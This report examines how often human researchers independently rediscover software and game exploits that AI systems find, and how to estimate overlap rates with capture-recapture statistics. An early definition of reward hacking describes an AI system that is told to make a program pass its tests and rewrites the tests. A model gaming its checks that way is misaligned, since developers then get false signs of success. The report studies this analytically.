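# How often humans independently find the exploits that AI systems discover

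## What counts as the same exploit, found independently

An exploit is a way to make a system do something its designers did not intend, to the finder's advantage. AI systems now find exploits in software, in games and in the tasks that developers use to train and test them. People were independently discovering the same flaws before these systems existed. The best-known case is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites.

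The Heartbleed bug entered OpenSSL on New Year's Eve 2011 (The Register, 2014). Its programmer had forgotten to check the size of an incoming message, which let strangers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Nobody reported it for a little over two years, and then two parties found it within about two weeks of each other. *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) puts the first discovery at around 21 March 2014. Neel Mehta of Google's security team reported the flaw to OpenSSL on 1 April. Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found it on the morning of 3 April and reported it that afternoon to a Finnish agency, which described the discovery in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (Eronen, 2014).

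Heartbleed, the standard example of two people finding the same flaw, is also an example of a human reader and a machine finding the same flaw. Mehta read the source code "line by line", according to Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014). Codenomicon had built a tool that sent encryption software unexpected messages and recorded how it reacted, as its chief executive, David Chartier, explained in International Business Times' *Heartbleed Bug*. A later retelling, ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files*, says both teams ran automated tests, but Mehta's own account contradicts this.

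Security researchers call a find a rediscovery when the second finder did not learn of the flaw from the first. This report is concerned with the overlap rate, the share of AI-found exploits that a specified group of humans also found independently within a specified time. The reverse overlap is the share of human-found exploits that an AI system also finds.

### What the exploits have in common

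A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that someone can exploit, and a zero-day is a vulnerability its maker does not yet know about. A degenerate strategy wins under the rules as written but defeats their purpose, as when a football team leading by one goal keeps the ball by the corner flag until time runs out. A reward hack is a degenerate strategy that an AI system uses in training or testing to score highly without doing the intended task. For example, a system told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests.

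In each case, somebody wrote rules with a purpose in mind, and the rules permit something contrary to that purpose. The purpose may be unwritten. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, cover conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Somebody then has to decide what the implicit policy was. For software, the cataloguers generally accept the supplier's word that a vulnerability exists. A game developer may decide that a glitch is fun and leave it in. With a reward hack, whoever set the task decides. Any count of exploits therefore depends on somebody's view of what the designers meant, even before human and AI discoveries are compared.

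### How machines find them

One method is trial and error against a score. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions, drops the low scorers, and copies the rest with random changes. The score is the only information either procedure has about the designer's purpose. If a loophole scores higher than the intended task, and the search finds it often enough for it to have an effect, later rounds will favour it.

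Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Many modern fuzzers save the inputs that reach new parts of the code and build further inputs from them. The method requires no understanding of what the program is for, and it works best on flaws that produce a visible failure.

Language-model agents work more like a human auditor. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) placed a program and its source code in a container without internet access and used a one-paragraph prompt to ask one of Anthropic's models to find a vulnerability. The model typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie, and ran the program to check. It repeated this until it finished with either a bug report and a demonstration or no finding. A fresh copy of the model then judged whether each reported bug was real and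 interesting.

The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to hold interesting bugs, and each copy of the model started from a different file so that the copies wouldn't find the same bug hundreds of times. A thousand runs of one model should not be counted as a thousand independent researchers.

### Could a human, had a human, would a human

When an AI system finds a flaw, asking whether a human would have found it can mean asking whether a skilled person could find it at all, whether somebody already had, or whether somebody would within, say, a year.

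Whether a human had found an exploit, whether one could, and whether one would have found it before deployment are questions that can have very different answers. One example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, which had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a US government selection process. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. No human is known to have found the attack, but a human almost certainly could. It uses a hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematics, and earlier published work had already proved that an efficient way to find such a symmetry would permit an attack. Specialists therefore knew what to look for, though not whether it could feasibly be found. Whether a human would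 have found the attack before anyone deployed HAWK is unclear. The review was still running, and schemes are sometimes broken late in the process. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier round of standard-setting, was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

Asking whether humans could have found an exploit invites hindsight. Schneier wrote of Heartbleed, "In retrospect, the mistake should have been obvious", yet the bug sat in public code for two years because, by his account, no one took the time to review it. If a flaw looks easy once someone has pointed it out, it was findable in principle, but that is little evidence that anyone was going to find it.

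We can't always know whether a human had already found an exploit, because people who intend to use a flaw have good reason to keep it secret. Bloomberg reported that American spies had known of Heartbleed and used it, and the National Security Agency denied this. Mehta thought the story unlikely but added, "I don't know if we'll ever know". Carlini and colleagues write that a 16-year-old weakness in the media library FFmpeg was "missed by every fuzzer and human who has reviewed the code", but they can know this only of reviewers who would have reported it. An AI-only exploit is one that an AI found and no human is known to have found, whether or not a human could find it.

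Whether humans would find the same exploit independently depends on how much time and effort they are allowed. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, think it reasonable to assume that, given long enough, several parties will find any vulnerability. If so, the overlap rate for software that stays in use unchanged approaches 100% over time, and a rate given without a time limit means little. Effort is also easy to misstate. The run in which Carlini and colleagues found their most serious flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. A fair comparison would give humans the larger budget, since nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed.

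### When two finds are the same

When an AI system and a person each report a flaw in the same program, they may have found the same flaw, two flaws of the same type, or two flaws with the same effect. Heartbleed, for example, is a buffer over-read, a common type of flaw in which a program returns more of its memory than it should. Its effect, leaked secrets, is even more common. Matching by type or effect would give an overlap rate near 100% for almost any pair of competent searchers. Anyone deciding whether to patch or to worry needs to know whether both found the same flaw.

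Even that is harder than it sounds, because searchers often see only symptoms. Fuzzers produce crashes, and a common way to group them is by the stack trace, the list of functions the program was in the middle of running when it failed. The method assumes that similar crashes come from similar bugs, an assumption that, according to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), nobody appeared to have tested directly. The experiments in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) supply such a test for one small program, using the code changes that stopped each crash to work out which bug lay behind it:

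| Way of counting | Count |
|---|---|
| Crashing inputs that the fuzzer's coverage measure treated as unique | 57,044 |
| Distinct stack traces (top three functions) | 595 |
| Actual bugs | 9 |

Counting distinct stack traces overstated the number of bugs 66-fold, and about 16% of those traces matched crashes from more than one bug. If two teams compared crashes rather than causes, they could fail to recognize most of the bugs they had both found, or mistake different bugs for the same one.

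That experiment solved the problem by defining a bug by its fix, and the CVE Program takes a similar approach. Its rules separate vulnerabilities according to whether someone could fix them independently. If one error does harm only when another sets it off, the pair counts as a single vulnerability. When it is unclear whether two problems have separate fixes, they get one catalogue number, but when it is unclear whether two products share the faulty code, they get two. Herr and colleagues accept a looser standard, which also counts a flaw as rediscovered if the second one found is "deemed similar enough to be functionally identical". Choices like these will account for some of the difference between published rates.

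The fix test also works fairly well for games and training environments. Two tricks are the same exploit if one change to the game's code or to the scoring rule would remove both. Players may find the results odd. In speedrunning, where people try to complete a game as fast as possible, often with glitches, two ways through a wall may take months of separate practice and save different amounts of time, but they count as one exploit if the same faulty line of code allows both.

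### What breaks independence

A duplicate report describes a flaw that has already been reported, but it isn't necessarily an independent find. Herr and colleagues first relied on the "duplicate" labels in the bug tracker for Google's Chrome browser, then discovered that many of those duplicates came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting twice. Removing them, along with other corrections, lowered their rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Sources also define "collision" differently. ForAllSecure uses it for near-simultaneous finds, while Herr and colleagues use it for cases where a vulnerability known to one party becomes public.

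A published hint is the most obvious reason not to count a find as independent, but the hint has to concern the flaw in question. Mehta examined OpenSSL because two other flaws in encryption software had come to light that February and March. That news gave him a reason to look but no information about Heartbleed, so his discovery still counts as independent. His reason for looking does suggest that finds may cluster for reasons other than luck. If people had been discovering Heartbleed at random, at a steady rate of one every two years, the chance of a second find within 13 days of the first would be under 2%. The same news may have drawn several people to the code, or the timing may have been a coincidence. Chartier's explanation for Codenomicon's timing was simply that its new tool was ready, and people retell the story because the timing is so striking.

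An AI system that "finds" a known vulnerability may have read about it in training, so the find may not be independent. Carlini and colleagues prefer to test on zero-days for this reason. The problem mainly affects cases where a human found the exploit first, because that find may already be in the training data. Prior literature is a milder problem. The work that pointed towards HAWK's weakness was also available to the human reviewers, so it gave the AI no advantage over them.

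Independent rediscovery can be observed only until a fix is public. After that, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong, and there is little reason to report the flaw again. OpenSSL released its fix on 7 April 2014, six days after Mehta's report, and Codenomicon happened to find the flaw within those six days. A find on 9 April would not have been evidence of independent discovery. Records also miss some rediscoveries. OpenSSL's list credits only Mehta, so Heartbleed does not appear as a rediscovery in the data that Herr and colleagues took from OpenSSL, even though they use it as their opening example.

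Researchers can record an AI's find without revealing it, which leaves time for a human to find the same flaw independently. Carlini and colleagues did this by publishing cryptographic hashes of unpatched findings, short fingerprints that commit them to a document's exact contents without revealing those contents. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. If a human reports the same flaw in the meantime, the hash proves that the AI found it first, and the secrecy makes it more likely that the human had no help from the AI's find.

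Whether finds made with a shared tool count as independent depends on the question. Herr and colleagues count two parties who find a flaw with the same fuzzer, but not one fuzzer finding its own bug again. That rule fits their question of whether an attacker might also find the flaw. It works less well for comparing humans with AI if the human used the same model, because the overlap would then partly compare the model with itself. Sharing a tool also doesn't guarantee the same results. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, every run found the same three of nine bugs, but no run found more than five of the other six.

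### Who counts as a skilled human

In software security, the natural comparison group is people who find vulnerabilities for a living or for bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. They should have their usual tools, such as fuzzers and debuggers, but no language model. A rule that allowed only reading code would count Mehta's discovery but exclude Codenomicon's, which seems wrong because people built Codenomicon's tool and chose its targets. In cryptography, the group should be narrower. The person who directed the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, so the proper comparison is with the specialists who had reviewed the scheme.

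For games, the group is speedrunners, top competitive players and professional testers. Their skill is specific to a title, so a champion at one game may be a novice at another. The number of people searching a game can also range from a handful for an obscure title to thousands for a popular one.

Training environments have no such community. The people who know an environment best are usually the engineers who built it, and they have spent far more time getting it to work than trying to cheat it. To get a usable human baseline, someone would have to pay capable programmers or testers to score as highly as they can in the environment by any means. Where nobody has done that, the fact that no human has found a reward hack is weak evidence that it was hard to find.

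## How a rate is estimated from two lists of finds

In an invented example, an AI system and a team of human researchers search the same program for a month without contact. The AI finds 60 exploits (n_AI), the humans find 40 (n_human), and 12 appear on both lists (m). The overlap rate is m/n_AI, or 12/60, which is 20%. The reverse overlap is m/n_human, or 12/40, which is 30%. Both rates count the same 12 exploits, so they differ only because one list is longer than the other.

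### Estimating what neither side found

The two lists also give an estimate of how many exploits the program contains, including those that nobody found. The method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains it with an example about frogs. You catch 41 frogs in a pond, band them and let them go. A week later, you catch 62 frogs, and six have bands. The banded share of the second catch should match that of the whole pond, so the pond holds about 41 × 62 / 6, or 424 frogs.

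With exploits, one searcher's list does the job of the bands. The AI found 12 of the humans' 40 exploits, or 30%. If the humans' list is a fair sample of everything there is to find, the AI found 30% of everything, and its 60 finds imply a total of 200:

N = n_AI × n_human / m = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The simple formula tends to overestimate when m is small. Geer recommends adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result, which gives 377 frogs and 191 exploits. With only twelve shared finds, a standard 95% interval for the exploits would run from about 117 to 265, even if every assumption behind the method held.

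It is easy to divide the overlap by the wrong list. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* derives the same formula, then works through an example in which a company's engineers find 40 bugs, outsiders find 20, and four bugs are on both lists. It divides the four by the outsiders' 20, treats the resulting 20% as the outsiders' detection rate, and estimates 100 bugs in all. But the outsiders found four of the engineers' 40 bugs, so their detection rate is 10% and their 20 finds imply a total of 200 bugs, which matches the formula.

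Rearranging the formula gives m/n_AI = n_human/N. If the two sides search independently and all exploits are equally easy to find, the overlap rate is the share of all exploits that the humans have found, and it doesn't depend on the AI's ability. A much better AI that found 120 of the 200 exploits would share about 24 of them with the humans, so the overlap rate would still be 20%, but the reverse overlap would double to 60%. A low overlap rate may therefore only mean that the humans have found few of the exploits, so on its own it isn't evidence that an AI finds things humans can't.

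### When some flaws are easy for everyone

Capture-recapture assumes that the population stays the same between catches and that every member is equally likely to be caught. The first assumption fails whenever a software maker fixes a reported flaw, because the next searcher can no longer find it. Researchers can avoid this by giving the human and AI searchers the same frozen copy of the program. The second assumption is much harder to meet, because some vulnerabilities are trivial to find and others are nearly impossible.

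Suppose that ten of the 12 shared exploits are so obvious that any competent searcher would find them. Setting those ten aside leaves 50 AI finds and 30 human finds, with two in common. The formula then gives 750 harder exploits, or 760 including the obvious ten. The estimated total has nearly quadrupled, even though the lists and the 20% overlap rate are unchanged. That 20% is a weighted average of 100% for the obvious exploits and 4% for the rest.

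The formula can be checked against a known total using data from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Eight AI models were given 265 historical code changes, each of which had introduced a vulnerability, and asked to find it. OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 202 and its older GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common. The formula gives a total of about 208 from those counts, which implies that the two models together missed one or two vulnerabilities, but they actually missed 59. All eight models missed the same 23, whereas independent errors at their individual rates would have left an expected number far below one. Two models from the same company probably resemble each other more than either resembles a human researcher, so the error for a human and an AI may be smaller, although their two lists alone cannot show by how much.

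The estimate can also be wrong with no sign of a problem. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied capture-recapture to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, where a separate ledger held the true count. When the only two logs lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average. In a simulation with three logs, Theodoro made losses a fifth heavier for actions that one of the logs could not record. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before. More lists help because they let a statistician model the dependence between pairs of lists, but the estimate always relies on some assumption about dependence that the data cannot test.

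Dependence can also push the estimate the other way. The 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* points out that attackers deliberately look at code that public fuzzing projects are known not to cover. Searchers who avoid code that others have searched share fewer finds, which makes m too small and N too large. A bounty hunter who knows that an AI has already searched a program has the same reason to look elsewhere.

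Geer describes a partial remedy from research on design reviews at Bell Labs, which is to sort the flaws into groups of similar difficulty and make a separate estimate for each. This works only if the searchers share some finds in every group. In the example above, they share only two finds among the hard exploits, so the estimate of 750 is very uncertain.

### Sparse or dense

Security researchers have argued for two decades about whether vulnerabilities are sparse, so that fixing one leaves noticeably fewer, or dense, so that fixing one makes no real difference. Geer compares taking one from six with taking one from six thousand. The answer largely determines how much two lists of finds overlap. Schneier (2014) observed in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* that if vulnerabilities are plentiful, the United States and China will mostly find different ones.

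Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful. He also wrote that when one person finds a vulnerability, another probably soon will or recently has, and he cited Heartbleed. The two claims are compatible because, as Schneier said, vulnerabilities are not all equally hard to find. A program can have a few flaws that everybody finds and many that hardly anybody does.

One way to test whether vulnerabilities are sparse is to see whether the rate of discovery falls over time. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked at four operating systems and at vulnerabilities grouped by the year they entered the software. He found no clear decline, except among vulnerabilities dating from 1999. A year later, Ozment replied in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* with more accurate dates for a single system, OpenBSD 2.2.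 People had found 39 of its original vulnerabilities in 30 months, and the two statistical models that fitted the data gave estimates of about 4 and about 11 remaining. Ozment's later work with more data still showed a decline, but a slower one. Neither researcher could correct for how many people were searching at any time, so discoveries might fall because fewer people are looking, or hold steady only because more are.

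Other approaches are less informative. Llansó and McNeil, in *Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments*, multiplied lines of code by assumed flaw rates and concluded that unknown vulnerabilities outnumbered known ones in four of five operating-system scenarios. Their total for Windows NT was 100, although Rescorla had already counted 111 in version 4.0 alone. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computation that the supply is effectively unlimited, since no general procedure can decide how an arbitrary program will behave. But that result covers all programs taken together and doesn't show that any particular program has many flaws. Even if the supply of obscure flaws were endless, everyone could still find the same few obvious ones.

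Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that vulnerabilities are sparse in the few projects that people have searched intensively, such as OpenSSL and Chrome, but that there is far more code outside those projects. On this view, no single overlap rate applies to all software. An AI working on Firefox is searching code in which people have been finding vulnerabilities for years, while an AI working on an obscure library may be the first to look.

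Two lists cannot show whether exploits in a given program are sparse or dense, either. In the invented example, the two sides found 88 different exploits. Fixing them all removes 44% of the exploits if the total is 200, which makes exploits look sparse, but only 12% if the total is 760, which makes them look dense.

AI may change how often finds overlap because it can examine more code. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* describes human searching as sparse sampling, in which attackers and defenders each examine a small part of the available code and so seldom find the same vulnerabilities. Its author guesses that Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. Later human finds in that code can test this guess. If they were a random draw from the severe vulnerabilities originally there, the models and tools should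 already have found about 70–80% of them. A much lower share would suggest either that the guess is too high or that humans are good at finding what AI misses.

### More searchers and more time

An overlap rate grows with the number of searchers and with time. If each searcher independently has a chance p of finding a particular exploit, the chance that at least one of k searchers finds it is 1−(1−p)^k. When p is 2%, that chance is 2% with one searcher, 18% with ten and 87% with a hundred, even though the exploit is equally hard to find in each case.

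The measured rate also depends on how much time is allowed. If a group finds a given exploit at a steady average rate λ, the chance that it does so within time t is 1−e^(−λt). Rescorla fitted such a curve to 1,391 vulnerabilities and got an average wait of 48.6 months, which implies a 6% chance of rediscovery within three months, 22% within a year and 71% within five years. He considered these figures too high, partly because the model assumes that somebody eventually finds every vulnerability. Even so, they show how one process can produce three different published rates. A study that relies on reports arriving before a patch comes out covers only the beginning of the curve. Ozment noted that Microsoft usually seemed to need less than three months to make a patch.

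A rate needs a stated population as well as a stated period, because "Humans also found 20% of the AI's exploits" could describe one tester working for a week or all the world's bounty hunters working for a year.

Both formulas assume that every exploit is equally difficult. When difficulty varies, the rate grows more slowly. In both cases in the table below, one searcher finds 5% of the exploits on average. In the mixed case, a tenth of the exploits are easy, and each searcher has a 41% chance of finding any given one. The rest are hard, and the chance is 1%.

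| Independent searchers | Share found, equal difficulty | Share found, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 50 | 92% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 67% |

The first few searchers find the easy exploits, leaving the hard ones for everyone after them. Using the simple formula to extrapolate from the overlap measured with a small team would therefore greatly overestimate what a large community would find.

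Real software has many levels of difficulty rather than two, and a power law often describes how the rate of new discoveries changes over time. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses a version in which the rate is proportional to t^(−α), where t is the time spent searching. A larger α means a steeper fall. If α is below 1, the total number of finds keeps growing for as long as the search continues, roughly as t^(1−α). If α is above 1, the total levels off. The paper takes α to be about 0.4 for bug-bounty hunters as a group and between 2 and 4 for a simple kind of fuzzer. At 0.4, searching ten times as long yields about four times as many finds. The fuzzer soon finds almost everything it can.

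The figure for bounty hunters comes from *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), in which Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 programmes on the HackerOne platform. They also found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in a given programme, so further progress depends on new people with different skills. This suggests that a hundred people working for a week would give a more informative human baseline than one person working for a hundred weeks. The decline they measured isn't purely due to difficulty, because new programmes also drew researchers away from old ones, which would reduce discoveries even if the remaining bugs were no harder to find.

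### Finds that never reach the lists

Both lists have been complete so far, but published lists are not. The biggest omission on the AI side is deliberate, since developers and researchers usually publish an AI's finds only if they are new. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests AI agents on mobile apps, reports 23 previously unreported findings. The count leaves out duplicates and anything already in the public record, including one rediscovered vulnerability in the ownCloud Android app. This rule is sensible for claiming credit, but it removes the cases that humans found first.

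A novelty filter can greatly reduce an overlap rate. Suppose that in the invented example the humans had published eight of the 12 shared exploits before the AI began. The filter would remove those eight, cutting the AI's list from 60 to 52 and the shared finds from 12 to four, so the overlap rate would drop from 20% to about 8%. If the humans had published all 12, the rate would be zero. Human finds can match a filtered list only if they were still unpublished at the time of filtering.

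To undo the filter, a developer would have to publish the number of finds before and after it. A writer on the Shostack + Friends Blog asked for something like this after Anthropic gave a figure of 2,100 vulnerabilities. The writer wanted to know whether the figure included known but unpatched flaws, and what fraction it was of everything Mythos had found.

The human list has gaps as well. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's record in vulnerability research, found that only 43% of the 2026 records in the public CVE catalogue name a finder. Those that do don't show whether the finder used AI. The share of credits going to people whom the catalogue had never credited before fell every year from 2022 to 2025, then rose to 70% in 2026. *SoK* links the rise to increasingly capable AI systems that anyone can use. If so, some of the apparently human finds are partly AI finds, and counting them as human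 inflates the overlap.

Secret finders, such as intelligence agencies, criminals and the firms that sell to them, appear on no public list. According to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, the United States has had a formal policy since 2010 for deciding which vulnerabilities to disclose, but the government does not publish the ones it keeps. Schneier inferred from the four zero-days in Stuxnet, an American and Israeli cyberweapon, that the U.S. stockpile probably held 100 or more. Outsiders rarely see such a collection, and the best-known exception is the private stockpile that RAND studied.

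Secret finds make the measured overlap too low. If people had already found ten of the 48 AI-only exploits in secret, the true overlap in the example would be 22 out of 60, or 37%. Secret finds are also probably harder than average. American officials use the term NOBUS, "nobody but us", for vulnerabilities that they believe no one else could find, and the National Security Agency prefers to keep these secret. Geer similarly remarks that the most skilled finders "are not talking". Public data therefore understate human ability most for the hardest exploits, which would also attract the most attention if only an AI reported them.

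### When no find matches

When m is zero, the capture-recapture formula can't be used because it divides by m. The measured overlap rate is then 0%, but the true rate could be well above that. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no match in n independent trials is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the rate. For more than a few dozen trials, this bound is very close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

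If humans found none of an AI's 30 exploits, the true overlap rate could be as high as about 10%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes 300 exploits without a match. A single case, such as the attack on the HAWK signature scheme, rules out almost nothing, because the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95%.

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, and often they aren't. If an AI finds ten flaws in a module that no human ever opened, all ten go unmatched for the same reason, so they count for little more than one trial. The rule also assumes that a match was possible. If a novelty filter has removed everything that humans had already published, the remaining exploits are certain to have no earlier human reports, and 3/n puts no limit on the true rate.

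## How often two human researchers find the same software flaw

Five studies published between 2005 and 2023 measured how often researchers independently find the same flaw, and their headline rates range from under 1% to about 22%. Much of the spread comes from differences in the period over which each study counted rediscoveries and the total it divided them by. The data end in 2022 or earlier, before large numbers of bug hunters had language models to help them, so they mostly reflect what people find without AI.

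### Second reports that arrive before a patch

Four of the five studies count a flaw as rediscovered if somebody else reports it between the first report to the software maker and the public fix. Ozment did this in 2005 using the bulletins in which Microsoft announces patches and thanks the people who reported each flaw. The bulletins for 2002 to 2004 covered 288 vulnerabilities. Microsoft credited no one for 106 of them, one finder for 168, and two or three independent finders for 14. People credited for the same flaw might have worked together, so Ozment read their published reports or emailed them, and counted a pair as independent only if at least one of the two said they were.

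Fourteen of the 182 credited flaws is 7.69%, the figure later papers quote, but 14 of all 288 flaws is 4.9%. Neither denominator is quite right, because Microsoft's staff presumably found some flaws themselves. If a single outsider then reported one of these, the bulletin would name only the outsider, and the overlap would not be counted.

Three of the 14 flaws took more than a year to patch, although Ozment says Microsoft rarely took more than seven months. We would expect this if a second report becomes more likely the longer a flaw stays open. Ozment could date both reports for five of the 14 flaws. The gaps between them were about six days, nine days, 45 days, 15 months and two years.

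The next estimates came from studies with other aims. In 2013, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner examined whether bug bounties were cheaper than hiring security staff. According to Herr and colleagues, they also estimated a rediscovery rate of 4.6% for Chrome and gave anecdotal evidence of a similar rate for Firefox. In 2015, Moussouris and Siegel estimated 9% for immature software and under 1% for hardened software, but their figures came from a simulation rather than a count of actual discoveries.

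Herr and colleagues then assembled 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity:

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

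Two-thirds of these vulnerabilities are in Chrome, so the overall rate of 12.7% mostly reflects that browser. The range in Herr and colleagues' summary, 10.8% to 21.9%, leaves out OpenSSL. OpenSSL's two rediscoveries are too few to support much of a conclusion. The 95% interval for its rate runs from under 1% to about 12%, and adding just Heartbleed, whose second finder is missing from the project's records, would raise the rate to about 5%.

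Android's 21.9% rate is high, but it covers only 17 months, starting just as researchers announced Stagefright, a flaw that let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a media message. Several of the duplicates concern the same media library. Many people probably searched that code at once because of the news, so the rate may reflect this temporary attention more than how often researchers find the same phone flaws in general.

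Some of the 195 rediscoveries in the Chrome figure are early cases of a human and an automated system finding the same flaw. Herr and colleagues removed duplicate reports by ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system, but kept cases in which ClusterFuzz and an outsider had both found a flaw. They reasoned that fuzzing is one of the ways Google secures Chrome, and that attackers can run fuzzers too.

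Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, had about ten times as much data. They collected 25,358 valid reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. They also separated flaws in stable releases, which the public uses, from flaws in development releases, which mostly testers use:

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
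|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws rediscovered | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Mean days to patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

The rediscovery rate for flaws in Chromium's development releases was half the rate for its stable releases. But flaws in development releases stayed open for less than a sixth as long, and fewer than a sixth as many outsiders reported them. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in development releases are easier to find, and that testing removes many of the easy ones before the public gets the software.

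The Chromium numbers support this well, and the Firefox numbers less so. Firefox's two rates are almost the same when divided by the days available, at 0.13% and 0.12% a day, so the argument depends on fewer people examining development releases. The count of reporters excludes Mozilla's own team, and more than half of that team's reports concerned development releases.

### Duplicate shares in bug bounties

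Bounty programmes tend to count duplicate reports, and the share of reports that are duplicates can be much higher than the share of flaws that more than one person found. If hunters report ten flaws once each, and ten more people then all report the same one of those flaws, half of the 20 reports are duplicates but the rediscovery rate is 10%. In the data that Atefi and colleagues collected, duplicates make up 15% of valid Chromium reports and 21% of valid Firefox reports, well above the rediscovery rates in the table.

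Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for others, gave Herr and colleagues figures from its internal records. It put the rediscovery rate at 16.9% for the most severe of its five tiers, 28.1% for the second and 25.8% for the third. These rates are higher than most of those from the browser studies, though they may be percentages of reports rather than of flaws.

Payment rules both lower and raise the number of duplicates reported. Duplicates typically earn nothing, so hunters have a reason to avoid code that many others are searching. But Herr and colleagues mention that some hunters submit the same flaw repeatedly under different names, and each alias the programme misses is counted as another independent finder.

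### A stockpile of secret flaws

All of these studies stop tracking a flaw when it is patched, so they can't show what happens to a flaw that stays secret for years. Ablon and Bogart (2017) followed flaws for much longer in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They analysed 207 exploits that a private group, which they call BUSBY, had collected between 2002 and 2016. They believe the collection resembles what a sophisticated state might hold.

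By March 2016, outsiders had found and published the flaws behind 75 of the 207 exploits, or 36%. BUSBY had disclosed another eight itself. Rewrites of the software had removed 21 without anyone reporting them as vulnerabilities. As far as anyone knew, 79 were still secret, and the status of the other 24 was uncertain. The 40% collision rate that Ablon and Bogart report for the whole 14 years includes the eight that BUSBY disclosed, which aren't rediscoveries.

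Exploit developers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart thought most of their exploits stopped working because the code changed, and less often because someone else had found the flaw. One vulnerability researcher said, "I have never cursed a bug bounty for foiling my plans." But BUSBY's records list 75 flaws lost because someone else found them and 21 lost because the code was rewritten.

For shorter periods, Ablon and Bogart simulated an owner who checks the stockpile at regular intervals and discards any flaws that have become public. The median loss was 5.76% of the stockpile with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days.

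BUSBY kept adding flaws throughout the 14 years, so few of them had anything like 14 years in which someone could find them. At a constant 5.7% a year, 56% of the flaws would be public after 14 years (1 − 0.943^14). Only 40% were, but the later additions could explain the gap, so it isn't good evidence that the easy flaws were found first and the rest were harder to find.

A better test uses the 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were clearly either secret or published by outsiders. These exploits stayed secret for a combined total of about 434 years. At a rate of 5.7% a year, outsiders should have found about 25 of them, but they found 63.

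The yearly figure is so much lower because it divides by the whole stockpile, including flaws in abandoned products, flaws that a rewrite had already removed, and flaws of uncertain status. In a typical year, only about 48% of the stockpile was live, meaning secret flaws in software that somebody still maintained. Dividing the year's losses by the live flaws plus the newly published ones gives roughly 11%. The lower figure may be more useful for estimating how fast a stockpile shrinks, but the higher one is closer to the chance that someone else will find a particular live flaw.

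That chance also appears to fall with time. Outsiders published 26 of the 127 flaws (20%) within a year of BUSBY's discovery. In each of the next five years, they published between 8% and 12% of those that were still secret and under observation. Ablon and Bogart treat the risk as roughly constant because their confidence bands are wide, and they calculate an average life of 6.9 years on that assumption. But they also note the steep early losses, and a simple comparison of the first year with the next seven gives a p-value of about 0.005. That value is somewhat too low because the first year was singled out after seeing the data. Half of the flaws were public after about five years, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 7.6 years.

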